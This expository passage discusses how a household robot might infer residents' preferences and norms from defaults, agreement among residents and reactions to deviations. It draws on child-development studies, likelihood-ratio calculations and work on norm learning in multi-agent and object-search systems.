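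Defaults are a subtler case, because the person could have chosen otherwise but got the result by doing nothing. Adults usually infer a weaker preference when someone accepts a default than when someone switches away from it. In *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences* (2025), Liu, McKenzie and Schachner tested whether adults make this inference automatically. They told 120 adults about children choosing between broccoli and chocolate after the children's parents had marked one as a good choice. Participants rated each child's taste from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more).

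| What the child took | Parents had marked it | Parents had marked the other |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Chocolate | 3.87 | 3.84 |

Adult participants treated a child's choice of broccoli as weaker evidence of a preference when the parents had recommended it, but hardly did so for chocolate. Liu and colleagues explain this as causal reasoning, in which a default weakens the evidence for a preference only if it supplies another plausible reason for the choice. A child may eat broccoli because the parents advised it, but most children would eat chocolate without being told to. The result held on a finer rating scale, so it is unlikely that the chocolate ratings had simply reached the top of the scale. The children in the story still had to pick a snack, so the study tests recommendations more than settings that apply when nobody acts. A sample of 7- and 8-year-olds showed the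 opposite pattern from the adults, which the researchers have not yet explained.

Homes are full of passive defaults. The thermostat is at 21 degrees because it came that way, and the dishwasher runs the eco programme because that is the first button. If nobody has touched the thermostat in a year, the robot has only weak evidence that anyone likes 21 degrees. If Ana turns it down to 19 every time a guest turns it up, the robot has much better evidence that she prefers 19. A default may also carry a norm. If Ben set the heating timer and Ana leaves it alone, she may be comfortable, or she may be deferring to what she regards as a household decision.

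The robot will set some of the defaults itself. Suppose it concludes after a week that Ana likes the blue mug and puts it out for her every morning. She uses it because it is there. After a month, the log contains thirty more mornings with the blue mug, but the robot should not treat them as equally good evidence of her preference, because on most of them it chose the mug for her. It should record which mornings it did so, and sometimes let her pick a mug herself.

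## How much does it show that several people do the same thing?

When Ben and Chloe come home after their month away, they take off their shoes at the front door, as Ana has done all month. Seeing three people do this is better evidence of a household norm than seeing one person do it thirty times. How much better depends on whether the three would have taken off their shoes even without a norm, and on whether they acted independently of each other.

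### One person twice or two people once

Preschool children treat two people making the same choice differently from one person repeating it. In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues (2015) had children watch either one or two demonstrators pick objects. The chosen kind made up 18%, 50% or 100% of the objects available, the same shares as in the squirrel experiment. A lone demonstrator made the same choice twice in a row, so the children in that condition also saw the choice repeated.

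When the children watched one demonstrator, they treated the choice as only that individual's taste. When they watched two demonstrators make the same choice, they expected others of the same kind to share the preference. They expected agents of a different kind to share it only in the 18% condition, where both demonstrators had clearly passed over most of what was there.

The children took into account both how many people agreed and how unlikely each choice was to happen by chance. But they were generalising a preference, and a preference doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, even when many people share it.

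Even infants tie a stated preference to the person who stated it. Liu and Sun (2018), in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, showed thirty 13-month-olds in Shanghai a video of an actor who picked up one of two objects and said "I like this" in Mandarin, until the infants lost interest. The researchers then changed the objects' colours and swapped their positions. When the same actor then chose the other shape, the infants looked for 27.9 seconds in total, compared with 15.2 seconds when the actor chose the original shape in its new colour. In such studies, longer looking usually indicates surprise. When a new actor made the same two choices, the infants looked about equally long at each (13.7 and 14.7 seconds), and thirty other infants showed the same pattern in a second experiment. If Ana tells the robot that she likes the blue mug, it could reasonably offer her a green one of the same shape,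 but it has learned nothing about which mugs Ben likes.

*Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood* (Zhao, Baron and Hamlin, 2016) separated agreement from repetition more directly. Children aged 2 to 5 watched toy Smurfs dance. In one condition, four Smurfs did the same dance once each. In the other, one Smurf did it four times while the other three sat and watched. Then one new Smurf did the familiar dance, and another did a different dance. The 2- and 3-year-olds responded the same way in both conditions, as they would if they tracked only how often a dance occurred, though they may just have forgotten who danced what.

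When the two new Smurfs gave different names for an unfamiliar object, 81% of the 5-year-olds accepted the name from the Smurf with the different dance if they had seen four dancers agree, but only 29% did if they had seen one dancer repeat himself. Only 34 children of that age took part, so these percentages are imprecise.

Of the 81 children who saw the four dancers do the same dance, 57 said they liked the Smurf with the different dance more, although the researchers had expected them to side with the conformist. The children seem to have noticed that the group shared a dance but seen nothing wrong with doing another.

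### What the behaviour is about

Some kinds of behaviour are more likely to be shared than others, even before anyone has counted how many people do them. In *Is It Personal or Is It Social?*, Flanagan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 420 children in the United States and China, with an average age of about 4. Each child watched one agent perform a sequence of actions, which the experimenters described as being about the agent's preferences, the names of things, what objects are for, or the rules of a game. The child then predicted what a new agent would do.

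Children generalised names the most and preferences the least, with object functions and game rules in between. The researchers also varied whether the sequence looked random, and found that this evidence and the children's culture each mattered more in some domains than in others. A robot could start from similar expectations. If Ana calls the spare room "the office", Ben probably does too. Her choice of mug is almost no evidence of his, and the way she loads the dishwasher is moderate evidence of how he does it.

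Three-year-olds sometimes infer a rule from far less evidence than this. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt, Butler and colleagues showed them an adult acting once, without any word or behaviour to indicate a norm. The children still inferred one, and objected when someone else "broke" it. The researchers called them "promiscuous normativists". In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (2011), Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello had already left out phrases such as "this is the way it goes".

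It seems odd that preschoolers would treat one person's repeated choice as a personal preference but one person's single action as a rule for everyone. Age probably doesn't explain the difference, since the children were about the same age. But the tasks differed in what the children saw and what the experimenters measured.

In the study by Diesendruck and colleagues, children watched a demonstrator choose among things and could see the alternatives. People ordinarily show what they like by making such choices. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) note that in some contexts young children treat almost any confident, intentional action on a novel artefact as the way it is done, whether or not the adult is teaching them. A new tool may well have a correct use, whereas there is no correct toy to pick from a box. This fits the finding by Flanagan and colleagues that participants generalised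 the functions of objects more readily than preferences.

The measures also differed. A child asked to predict what someone else will choose can easily answer that tastes vary. Schmidt's team instead watched for objections to a person who acted differently. Such objections show whether the child thinks there is a right way, but not whether the child would have predicted that everyone follows it.

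A robot shouldn't treat a small child's objection as proof that the household has a rule. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) found that young children will enforce even norms they have made up themselves, apparently regardless of how much they worked with others to make them up. A 3-year-old cousin who tells the robot that it is stacking the cups wrong may have seen Ben stack them differently just once.

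### From what a group does to what its members should do

Older children infer rules from what groups do. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be* (2017), Roberts, Gelman and Ho invented two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in morally neutral ways, such as which berries they ate. Participants then met an individual who didn't conform, such as a Hibble who ate the berries more typical of Glerks. Children aged 4 to 13 judged this negatively, though less so with age. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, adults did not make the same judgements. A further experiment found that the effect came from what the group regularly did, not from what the individual regularly did.

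Nobody had told the children that Hibbles minded which berries anyone ate. The children assumed on their own that there was a rule, and a robot would do the same if it took "everyone here does this" to mean "everyone here must do this".

Adults can also confuse what is common with what is right. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites a survey in 30 European countries in which people who thought questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, was more common also tended to find it more justifiable. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because people who approve of something do it more and mix with others who do. Based on five studies with 629 children and adults, Tworek and Cimpian suggest that people move from "common" to "right" because they tend to explain a regularity by the nature of the things involved, and then conclude that it is good. For example, they think people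 give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and so conclude that giving roses is right.

If the robot asks Chloe why the bread is in the fridge, she may say that bread belongs there, even though Ben once put it there to keep ants off it and nobody moved it back. Her answer sounds like a rule, but she may only be guessing from the same pattern the robot has seen.

Infants have some grasp of the link between conformity and approval. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured 11-month-olds' pupils, which widen with surprise. The infants were surprised when others disapproved of and excluded someone who behaved like everyone else, or approved of and included someone who behaved differently.

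The review *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) cautions against reading too much into infants' looking times and pupil responses. These measures alone can't show whether an infant expects people to do something or thinks they ought to do it. An infant might predict disapproval as one predicts rain, without any view about what ought to happen.

### How much evidence agreement adds

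A likelihood ratio can measure how strongly agreement supports a norm. It is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Suppose the robot knows that Ana takes off her shoes, and is working out whether the household has a norm or Ana has a preference or habit of her own. Both explanations predict Ana's behaviour equally well, so only the other residents' behaviour can help the robot choose between them.

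If there is a norm, assume that each further resident follows it with probability 0.9, since people forget and make exceptions. If there is none, assume that each of them does the same thing anyway with probability *q*, the share of people elsewhere who do it. If the residents act independently, the probabilities multiply. For *k* further residents who all conform, the norm gives a probability of 0.9^k and its absence gives q^k, so the likelihood ratio is

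0.9^k / q^k = (0.9/q)^k

The examples in the table are only illustrations, with invented shares.

| Behaviour | Share elsewhere (*q*) | One further resident | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating soup with a spoon | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Taking shoes off at the door | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 10.5 |
| Putting the kitchen chairs up on the table at night | 0.05 | 18 | 324 | 104,976 |

With Ben and Chloe, *k* is 2. If half of all people take their shoes off at home, the agreement is 3.24 times as probable under a norm as without one, which is modest evidence. If all three put the chairs up at night, which hardly anyone does, the ratio is 324. The ratio determines only how far the robot should move from its starting opinion, so a norm that was very improbable at first may still be improbable afterwards.

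A ratio of 1 means that agreement is uninformative, not that there is no norm. Most families would object if someone drank their soup straight from the pan, but the robot can't learn this by watching them use spoons, because nearly everyone would use a spoon even without a norm. If *q* is above 0.9, the formula wrongly treats agreement as evidence against a norm. A rule does not normally make people less likely to do what they would have done without it, so the assumed rate of compliance should never be lower than *q*.

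A poor estimate of *q* can do more harm than a missing resident. In a country where nearly everyone takes their shoes off at home, *q* is about 0.9 and Ben and Chloe add no evidence, but where almost nobody does, the same two people give a ratio of 324. A robot that uses an estimate from another country could therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

The exponent *k* is the number of people, not the number of occasions, so the ratio would not change if Ben took off his shoes on another thirty evenings.

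Someone who doesn't conform counts against the norm by a factor of 0.1/(1 − *q*). If Ben takes off his shoes, Chloe keeps hers on, and *q* is 0.5, the ratio is 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, so the evidence leans against a norm. With the chairs, where *q* is 0.05, one conformer and one dissenter still give a ratio of 1.9 in favour of a norm. In a family of three, a teenager in a bad mood could change the result, so the robot should check whether she usually conforms before counting her as a dissenter.

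### Why people act alike without a norm

The formula multiplies probabilities because it assumes that, without a norm, Ben's behaviour is independent of Ana's. This is rarely true of people who live together. *q* should therefore be the probability that Ben does something given that Ana does it and they live together, which can be much higher than the proportion of people elsewhere who do it.

One reason is that people copy each other. Suppose there is no norm about the chairs, but Ben and Chloe each have an 80% chance of copying what Ana does, and otherwise behave like people elsewhere. Each then has a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81 chance of putting the chairs up. The ratio for two people falls from 324 to (0.9/0.81)², or 1.23, so the robot has learned almost nothing about whether there is a norm. Copying doesn't rule out a norm, though. Chloe may have copied her mother at six and, by sixteen,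 come to see putting the chairs up as the proper way to leave a kitchen.

Physical convenience makes everyone act alike for a single reason, which puts a ceiling on what agreement can show. Say that 5% of people elsewhere hang their keys inside the larder door. The robot thinks there is a 30% chance that something about this house, such as a row of hooks there, would lead 90% of its residents to do so without any norm. The probability that both Ben and Chloe do it without a norm is

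0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.05² ≈ 0.245

With a norm, the probability that both people do it is 0.9² = 0.81, so the ratio is 3.3. Adding residents hardly helps, because even if twenty people all did the same thing, the ratio could not rise above 1/0.3, or 3.33. Checking for an ordinary explanation can help more than finding another person who conforms. If the robot looks at the larder door, finds no hooks, and lowers its estimate for such an explanation from 30% to 3%, the ratio for the same two people rises to about 30.

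Residents may also share a taste. Ana, Ben and Chloe all put on the same radio station in the kitchen, and each would do so with no one else home. Couples often choose each other partly for what they have in common, and children grow up with what their parents like. If the robot found a different station playing, it would be silly to change it back just because the family usually listens to the other one.

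Finally, everyone may have the same practical reason for doing something. All three run the kitchen tap for a few seconds before filling a glass because the first water comes out warm. None of them cares whether the others do it. Bicchieri's umbrellas are another example.

It helps to consider who suffers from a lapse. If Chloe doesn't run the tap, only she drinks warm water, so the family has little reason to have a rule. If she leaves the freezer door ajar, everyone's food thaws, so a rule is much more likely. This is only a rough guide, because families also have norms about harmless things, such as which fork goes where, and put up with plenty of things that do cause harm.

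### Small homes and guests

In a home with one resident, no one else can agree, so *k* is 0 and the ratio is always 1. The home may still have a norm, though. If Ana lived alone, she could expect every visitor to take off their shoes, and the robot would have to learn this from visitors or her.

In a home with two residents, at most one other person can do what the first does. Their agreement gives a ratio of 1.8 for shoes and 18 for chairs, before allowing for couples copying each other. Many households are this small, so for much of what a robot sees, counting the people who do the same thing will settle little, however long it watches. The robot will have to rely on what people say and how they react when someone acts differently.

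Guests add people to the count, and they bring habits from other homes. Suppose Ben's colleague Priya keeps her shoes on in her own flat but takes them off here. Neither a taste for clean floors nor a habit formed in this hall explains that. But she may have seen the row of shoes by the door and taken hers off to be polite. Her behaviour then shows that she thought there might be a rule, and she has known the house for less time than the robot has. The robot would have stronger evidence of a rule if she had walked past an empty mat with her shoes on and Ana had asked her to go back and take them off.

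Guests who keep their shoes on are also hard to interpret. There may be no norm against shoes, the norm may not cover guests, or the hosts may mind but be too polite to say so.

The robot also has to work out whether a rule it has found applies to guests. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, treat this kind of question as statistical inference. The learner compares the narrow hypothesis that the rule covers only one group with the wide hypothesis that it covers everybody. If all the known violations come from one group, that favours the narrow hypothesis, because if the rule covered everybody, we would expect violations by people outside that group too.

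For example, three guests stay with a family of three for a weekend, and the robot learns of four breaches of a rule about wet towels, all by residents. If the rule covered all six people and each was equally likely to break it, the chance that every breach would be a resident's is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. If it covered only residents, the chance would be 1. The evidence favours the narrow rule by 16 to 1 if people would point out a guest's breach as readily as a resident's. In most homes they would not, so the evidence is weaker than that.

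Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults and 120 children members of one of two unfamiliar groups breaking a new rule. Adults and 7- to 8-year-olds adjusted their judgements to the statistical evidence, while 5- to 6-year-olds applied the rule to everyone whatever the evidence. Both adults and children applied the rule to everyone more often than a Bayesian model with no initial bias did. *Is children's norm learning rational?* (2021), a meta-analysis by the same researchers two years earlier, found that children learn the scope of norms either as the evidence warrants or with a bias towards including everyone. A robot with the same bias would sometimes hold guests to rules that don't apply to them.

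### Predicting where people leave things

A robot looking for lost keys also has to decide how much to rely on what people in general do. PerSim, the method Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built for this in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, combines a prediction based on the whole population with one based on the resident's personality.

The researchers surveyed 200 adults online. Each took a ten-item test of the Big Five personality traits and answered questions about 15 household objects that people often mislay. For each object, participants listed the rooms where they kept it and the things usually near it, and gave it a rigidity score from 1 (its place is random) to 5 (its place is fixed). This produced 3,000 records. Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets had the highest average rigidity, at 4.3 or more. Objects such as the phone charger scored 3.8 or less, and the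 mug scored in between.

The predicted probability of each room is

p = α · p_personal + (1 − α) · p_population

where the weight α depends on the object's average rigidity ρ:

α = (4.3 − ρ) / (4.3 − 3.8), limited to the range from 0 to 1

PerSim uses only the population's prediction for an object with a rigidity of 4.3 or more, and only the personal prediction for one with 3.8 or less. Suppose an object scores 4.1, which makes α 0.4. If 70% of people keep it in the kitchen, but the personal prediction for Ben is 40%, PerSim gives the kitchen 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 58%. The researchers set both thresholds at natural gaps in the survey scores and did not tune them on the results.

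The team trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the survey answers instead of following real people around their homes for weeks. They had the model generate 14 days of object movements for 16 personality profiles in five simulated homes, which yielded 27,976 valid actions. The survey participants rated a sample of these movements as fairly plausible, at 3.85 out of 5 on average. The team then trained a predictor on the simulated movements and compared three strategies by search cost, which is the expected number of rooms visited plus a penalty for checking the wrong spots within a room.

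| | Fixed objects | Middle group | Variable objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct room, population prediction | 78.4% | 52.1% | 47.8% |
| Correct room, personal prediction | 78.0% | 54.3% | 61.0% |
| Search cost, personal prediction compared with population | −4.1% | −5.5% | −11.6% |
| Search cost, PerSim's mixture compared with population | −3.7% | −6.4% | −12.0% |

Personal predictions helped most with objects that people leave in various places, and didn't help at all in guessing which room a toothbrush was in. Over all the objects, the mixture cut search effort by 7.8%, while always personalising cut it by 7.3%, so deciding when to personalise added only half a percentage point. The gains from using personality profiles may also be overstated. The generator was built to make simulated residents move things according to their profiles, which gives an advantage to a predictor that uses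 the same profiles.

In blind comparisons, however, participants usually preferred the population's prediction to the personal one, even for variable objects, where personality should have mattered most. Excluding ties, which made up 15.3% of comparisons, they chose the personal prediction 28.4% of the time for fixed objects and 36.3% for variable ones. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005) and in the predicted direction. In a separate test against participants' own reports, using each person's exact trait scores predicted the right room 61.1% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the nearest of the 16 profiles.

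PerSim predicts where an object is likely to be, and a regularity is enough for that. Its rigidity score doesn't measure whether the object ought to be there. Ana's toothbrush may stay in the bathroom for years, and nobody would mind if she moved it to the bedroom. The score doesn't directly measure generality either, because it reflects how fixed a place is for one person, not whether others use the same place. If everyone kept a favourite mug in a fixed but different spot, mugs would score 5, and PerSim would then fall back on the population's prediction when that prediction was least useful.

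The method also has no level for the household. It combines what people in general do with what people with Ana's personality do, and a rule that Ana, Ben and Chloe share in their home is neither. Li, Wang and colleagues list shared spaces and a home's own storage rules among the things their simulation leaves out.

The gap matters once the robot has found the object and has to put it away. Suppose the family agrees that the scissors go back in the kitchen drawer, and everyone complains when someone leaves them elsewhere, but they are usually on Chloe's desk. A survey would give the scissors a low rigidity score, and the robot should look for them on the desk first. But when it tidies up, it should put them in the drawer.

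## What do reactions to a deviation reveal?

When Chloe leaves the scissors on her desk, Ben tells her to put them back in the drawer. The robot already knew where the scissors usually are, but now it learns that Ben thinks they should be kept in the drawer. His remark is a sanction, which is any reaction that marks behaviour as wrong or right, from a raised eyebrow to praise. Sanctions are evidence of normative force because, as Hart argued, people criticise deviations from a rule but need not mind deviations from a shared habit.

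During Ana's month alone with the robot, she always took her shoes off, so the robot first sees how people react to shoes indoors when Chloe walks in wearing muddy trainers. But people also complain because they are tired or want something for themselves, so the robot has to consider what the critic personally stood to lose and how the person being criticized responds.

### Who reacts, and how the other person responds

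Suppose Chloe crosses the living-room carpet in her trainers, and Ben moves Ana's mug off the windowsill to make room for his seedlings.

If Ana asks crossly who moved her mug, the robot learns little about norms. The move affected her, so she would probably complain whether the household has a norm against it or she just wants the mug back. If she would complain 60% of the time with a norm and 50% without one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2 in favour of a norm. If she is the one who vacuums the carpet, her complaint about the trainers is weak evidence for the same reason.

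Third-party enforcement, a sanction by someone the deviation did not affect, is much stronger evidence. Chloe loses nothing when Ben moves the mug, so if she says "That's Mum's, put it back", a norm is a likely reason. If she would say this 20% of the time with a norm and 2% without one, her reaction is 10 times as likely with a norm. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) point out that people may conform just to please others and avoid sanctions, but that this doesn't obviously explain why they would correct someone else. In a shared home, though, hardly anyone is a complete outsider. Ben walks on the carpet too, and Chloe may be defending her mother or enjoying the chance to tell her father off.

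The person who deviated can also provide evidence. If Chloe calls out "Sorry, I forgot my keys!" before anyone speaks, she is treating shoes on the carpet as something that needs an excuse. If Ben answers "Fine, be quick", the robot also learns of a possible exception. When Ben says "Sorry, the seedlings needed the sun", he is also making an excuse for moving the mug, but if he says "Sorry, I didn't know you minded", he is treating the mug's place as Ana's preference. People also apologise just to calm someone down, so it helps to see what they do next time, especially when the person who objected is out.

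Chloe might instead reject Ben's criticism. If she says "Since when?", she denies that there is a rule. If she says "You had yours on yesterday", she challenges Ben's right to criticise but assumes that the rule binds him too, which is evidence of a household norm. If she says "They're brand new", she disputes only whether the rule covers this case. Similarly, if Ben tells Ana that it's his windowsill as well and Chloe agrees with him, the robot should doubt that any norm protects the mug's place.

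Silence is the hardest reaction to interpret. If Ben doesn't look up when Chloe walks past in her trainers, he may not mind, may not have noticed, or may be too tired for an argument. If Ana finds her mug by the sink and silently returns it to the windowsill, she shows that she wants it there but not whether she thinks Ben did anything wrong. Silence is evidence against a norm only to the extent that the person would have spoken up if the norm existed.

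### Children who correct a puppet

Researchers have used children's protests to test whether those too young to interview understand rules. In the first experiment in *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008), 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds watched an adult play with unfamiliar objects. In one task, the adult got a block into a gutter in two ways, by pushing it across a board with a bat and by tipping the board so that it slid in. In the experimental condition, the adult called the pushing "daxing" and treated the tipping as an accident. In the control condition, the adult presented both as equally good and named neither.

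After the child had taken a turn, a puppet called Max arrived and tipped the board twice. In the experimental condition, he had said he was going to dax, so tipping was a mistake. In the control condition, he had said only that he would show the child something. Each child did two tasks in each condition. A child who just disliked tipping would have protested equally in both conditions.

The researchers separated normative protest, such as "It does not go like this!", from imperative protest, such as "Take the stick!", which could express only what the child wanted. Three-year-olds made more normative protests when tipping was a mistake (t(23) = 3.32, p < 0.01), but two-year-olds did not (t(23) = 1.14). When the researchers counted both kinds of protest together, children protested more when tipping was a mistake, with no clear difference between the age groups.

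In a further experiment, 24 three-year-olds learned and played the game. Max then used the blocks for ordinary building, after announcing either that he would join the game or that he would rather build. Each child saw both conditions, and the children made more normative protests when Max had said he was playing (t(23) = 4.73, p < 0.01). A group of 24 two-year-olds, who played simpler games, also protested more in that condition (t(23) = 2.63), but hardly ever in normative words. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, varied the place instead, making the same act fine at one spot and a mistake at another.

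A robot can look for similar comparisons in which the act is the same but the suspected rule doesn't apply. If Chloe objects to flour on the table when Ben is serving dinner but not when he is baking, she isn't objecting to the flour alone. The robot can also look for cases in which the rule applies but the harm is missing. If Chloe is wearing brand-new trainers that leave no dirt and Ana still sends her back to the mat, Ana probably cares about more than protecting the carpet.

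Rakoczy and Schmidt take such protests to show that children understand the rules as agent-neutral, meaning they apply to anyone who plays. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much protest can reveal about early normative understanding. For instance, when Max said he would dax and then did something else, a child might have objected to the mismatch without thinking that anyone ought to dax in a particular way.

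The 2008 study also shows why silence is ambiguous. Children who had more often helped or corrected Max when he made practical mistakes in a warm-up also protested more in the main tasks (r = 0.46, or 0.32 after controlling for age). The researchers suggest that some quiet children noticed the mistake but were too shy to interfere. A guest who says nothing about Ben's shoes may also have noticed them and be too shy to comment.

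### Working out what a complaint was about

When someone complains, the robot has to identify what provoked the complaint. In *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2009) simulated a park in which software agents walk, eat and drop litter, and a few scold litterers. An observing agent records the three events before each scolding and calculates how often each sequence appears. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* describes a similar observer, which finds such patterns with a standard data-mining technique and discards a norm that no longer holds.

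Savarimuthu and colleagues give a worked example in which an observer considers ten scoldings. Littering came immediately before five of them, while eating followed by littering appeared in all ten. With a threshold of 50%, both patterns yield candidate norms, and "don't eat and then litter" ranks above "don't litter". The observer then asks a nearby agent whether the top candidate is a norm. If the answer is no, the observer asks about eating and littering separately.

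The ranking goes wrong because it measures the share of scoldings that came after an event, rather than the share of events that led to a scolding. Suppose the robot has watched Chloe come home 100 times and heard Ben scold her ten times. She dropped her bag in the hall before all ten scoldings and kept her shoes on before nine. But she drops her bag every time she comes home, so only 10% of bag-drops led to a scolding. She kept her shoes on just 12 times, and 75% of those led to one. To work out these rates, the robot also needs a record of the times when nobody complained.

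In the main simulation, 50 of the 100 agents littered and only five punished littering, each with a 6% chance of scolding when it saw it. After 100 rounds, the observer had two candidates above a threshold of 45%, and it singled out littering by asking another agent. The observer could therefore find the rule even though enforcement was rare. But the five punishers were acting on what the researchers call personal norms, and the observer could not tell from the scoldings whether the other 95 agents agreed. A household robot should likewise check a complaint with someone other than the person who made it.

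The method assumes that the observer can recognise a scolding and that it comes soon after the offence. Savarimuthu and colleagues give the counterexample of a speeding fine that arrives days later. Similarly, Ana may wait until dinner to bring up the carpet. They also looked only for things that agents did. If Ana tells Ben off for not wiping the hob, the robot's log contains no offending action, so the robot has to consider what Ben didn't do.

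The simulation used only negative sanctions, and the researchers note that not littering may seem too routine to earn praise. The same idea could help a robot interpret thanks. Nobody thanks Chloe for taking off her shoes, so if Ana thanks the plumber for doing so, she probably sees it as a favour, and the rule may not cover plumbers.

### Counting compliance as well as complaints

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, compared each possible norm with the hypothesis that there were no norms at all. Let *o* be the chance that someone notices a violation, *c* the chance that they sanction it if they notice, and *u* the chance of a complaint that has nothing to do with the norm. If the norm exists and someone violates it, the probabilities are

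P(complaint) = u + (1 − u) · o · c

P(silence) = (1 − u) · (1 − o · c)

Without a norm, the probabilities are *u* and 1 − *u*. Dividing each probability with a norm by the corresponding one without a norm gives the likelihood ratios in the table. The top row uses the researchers' values, and the other rows use invented ones.

| | *o* | *c* | *u* | Ratio for a complaint | Ratio for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
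| Cranefield and colleagues' simulations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 98 | 0.02 |
| A tactful family | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| The same family in a bad week | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

In the simulated society, seeing one violation go unpunished cuts the odds that a norm exists by a factor of fifty. In a tactful family, it barely changes the odds, because people let most lapses pass even when there is a norm.

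With this method, the robot also learns from the paths people choose. Suppose Chloe has four equally good routes to the kitchen, and only one avoids crossing the carpet in shoes. Without a norm, she would take that route 25% of the time. If there is a norm and people comply 99% of the time, the probability is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.9925, so seeing her take it gives a likelihood ratio of 3.97 in favor of the norm. Seeing her cross the carpet in shoes gives a ratio of 0.01.

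Each violation is therefore evidence against the norm, even if someone complains. With the simulation's values, the two ratios almost cancel, since 0.01 × 98 is 0.98. In the tactful family, 0.01 × 4.8 is about 0.05, so the robot would be less confident of a shoe rule after hearing Ben tell Chloe off than it was before she came in. If it allowed for Chloe forgetting 30% of the time, the product would be 1.4, and it would become slightly more confident. A robot needs a realistic estimate of how often each person slips before it can learn much from a telling-off. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) found that people's judgements move in the same directions.

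Cranefield's team tested the method on a network of 35 locations and compared it with two earlier ones. Savarimuthu and colleagues' method relied on sanctions, while Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi's relied on what agents avoided. In the table, precision is the percentage of the learner's plans that complied with the real norms, and recall is the percentage of compliant plans that the learner did not rule out. Both are averages after 20 observations.

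| Chance of violation | Combined method: precision / recall | Sanctions only | Avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The earlier methods inferred so many false prohibitions that they ruled out nearly every permitted plan. However, the comparison favoured the new method, because the simulated agents chose their plans by the procedure its formula assumes. The researchers also acknowledge that they expressed the norms in their own method's terms. Even with these advantages, about a third of the new method's plans broke a norm.

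A more serious problem for a home is that the method includes only two possibilities: there is a norm, or there is none and people occasionally complain for unrelated reasons. It doesn't include the possibility that Ana simply likes her mug on the windowsill. At the simulation's values, two complaints from her would raise the odds of a norm by a factor of about 9,600, although she might complain every time for purely personal reasons. The method also marks every sanction with the same symbol, whoever gives it, and doesn't record whether the offender accepted it. Hart treated that acceptance as part of what makes something a rule.

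Later work has extended the data that such programs use and the range of norms they can find. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, looked for norms in records of real political events. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) replaces a fixed list of candidate norms with a random search through a grammar of possible norms, and tries this method on a simulated robot arm.

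### Learning to predict disapproval

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave their software agents no list of candidate norms. In one game, sixteen agents plant and eat berries, and berries of each colour grow faster the more of the field that colour fills. The agents would do best to agree on one colour, but half prefer red, half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. An agent can zap another nearby, which freezes it for 25 steps. If the target is zapped again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points.

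Each agent uses a record of all the zaps to train a classifier, a program that predicts from a scene whether the group would disapprove. An agent gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't. Groups with these classifiers concentrated more on one colour and earned more than groups without them. They zapped about as much, but directed more of the zapping at agents who deviated from the group's pattern. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

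This system treats an agent as approving of another whenever it could zap the other but doesn't. A household robot that adopted the same rule would make serious mistakes. If Chloe spends ten minutes in the living room in her trainers before Ana objects, a robot that checks once a second would log about 600 approvals and one disapproval. Vinitsky's team averaged the two kinds of example separately so that the approvals would not outweigh the rare punishments, but the robot would still be wrong to record Ana's ten minutes of patience as approval.

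In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from sanctions they observed themselves gained less than agents with access to all sanctions. A robot hears only what people say near it, and parents often wait to criticize in private. Recording every room would provide more examples, but few families would want a robot to record their arguments.

The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they continued the training in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. They could not establish the cause, but one possibility is that after the agents stopped doing what the group punished, the classifiers received no new examples of it and stopped classifying it as wrong.

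### Rules that nobody breaks

A household robot faces the same shortage of examples. Three people who each come home once a day make about 1,100 arrivals a year. If they forget the shoe rule 1% of the time, they break it about 11 times. If someone comments on a third of those lapses and the robot is there for half of the comments, it will hear fewer than two complaints a year. More serious rules may produce even less evidence because people take more care not to break them, and a family may go ten years without anyone leaving the gas on.

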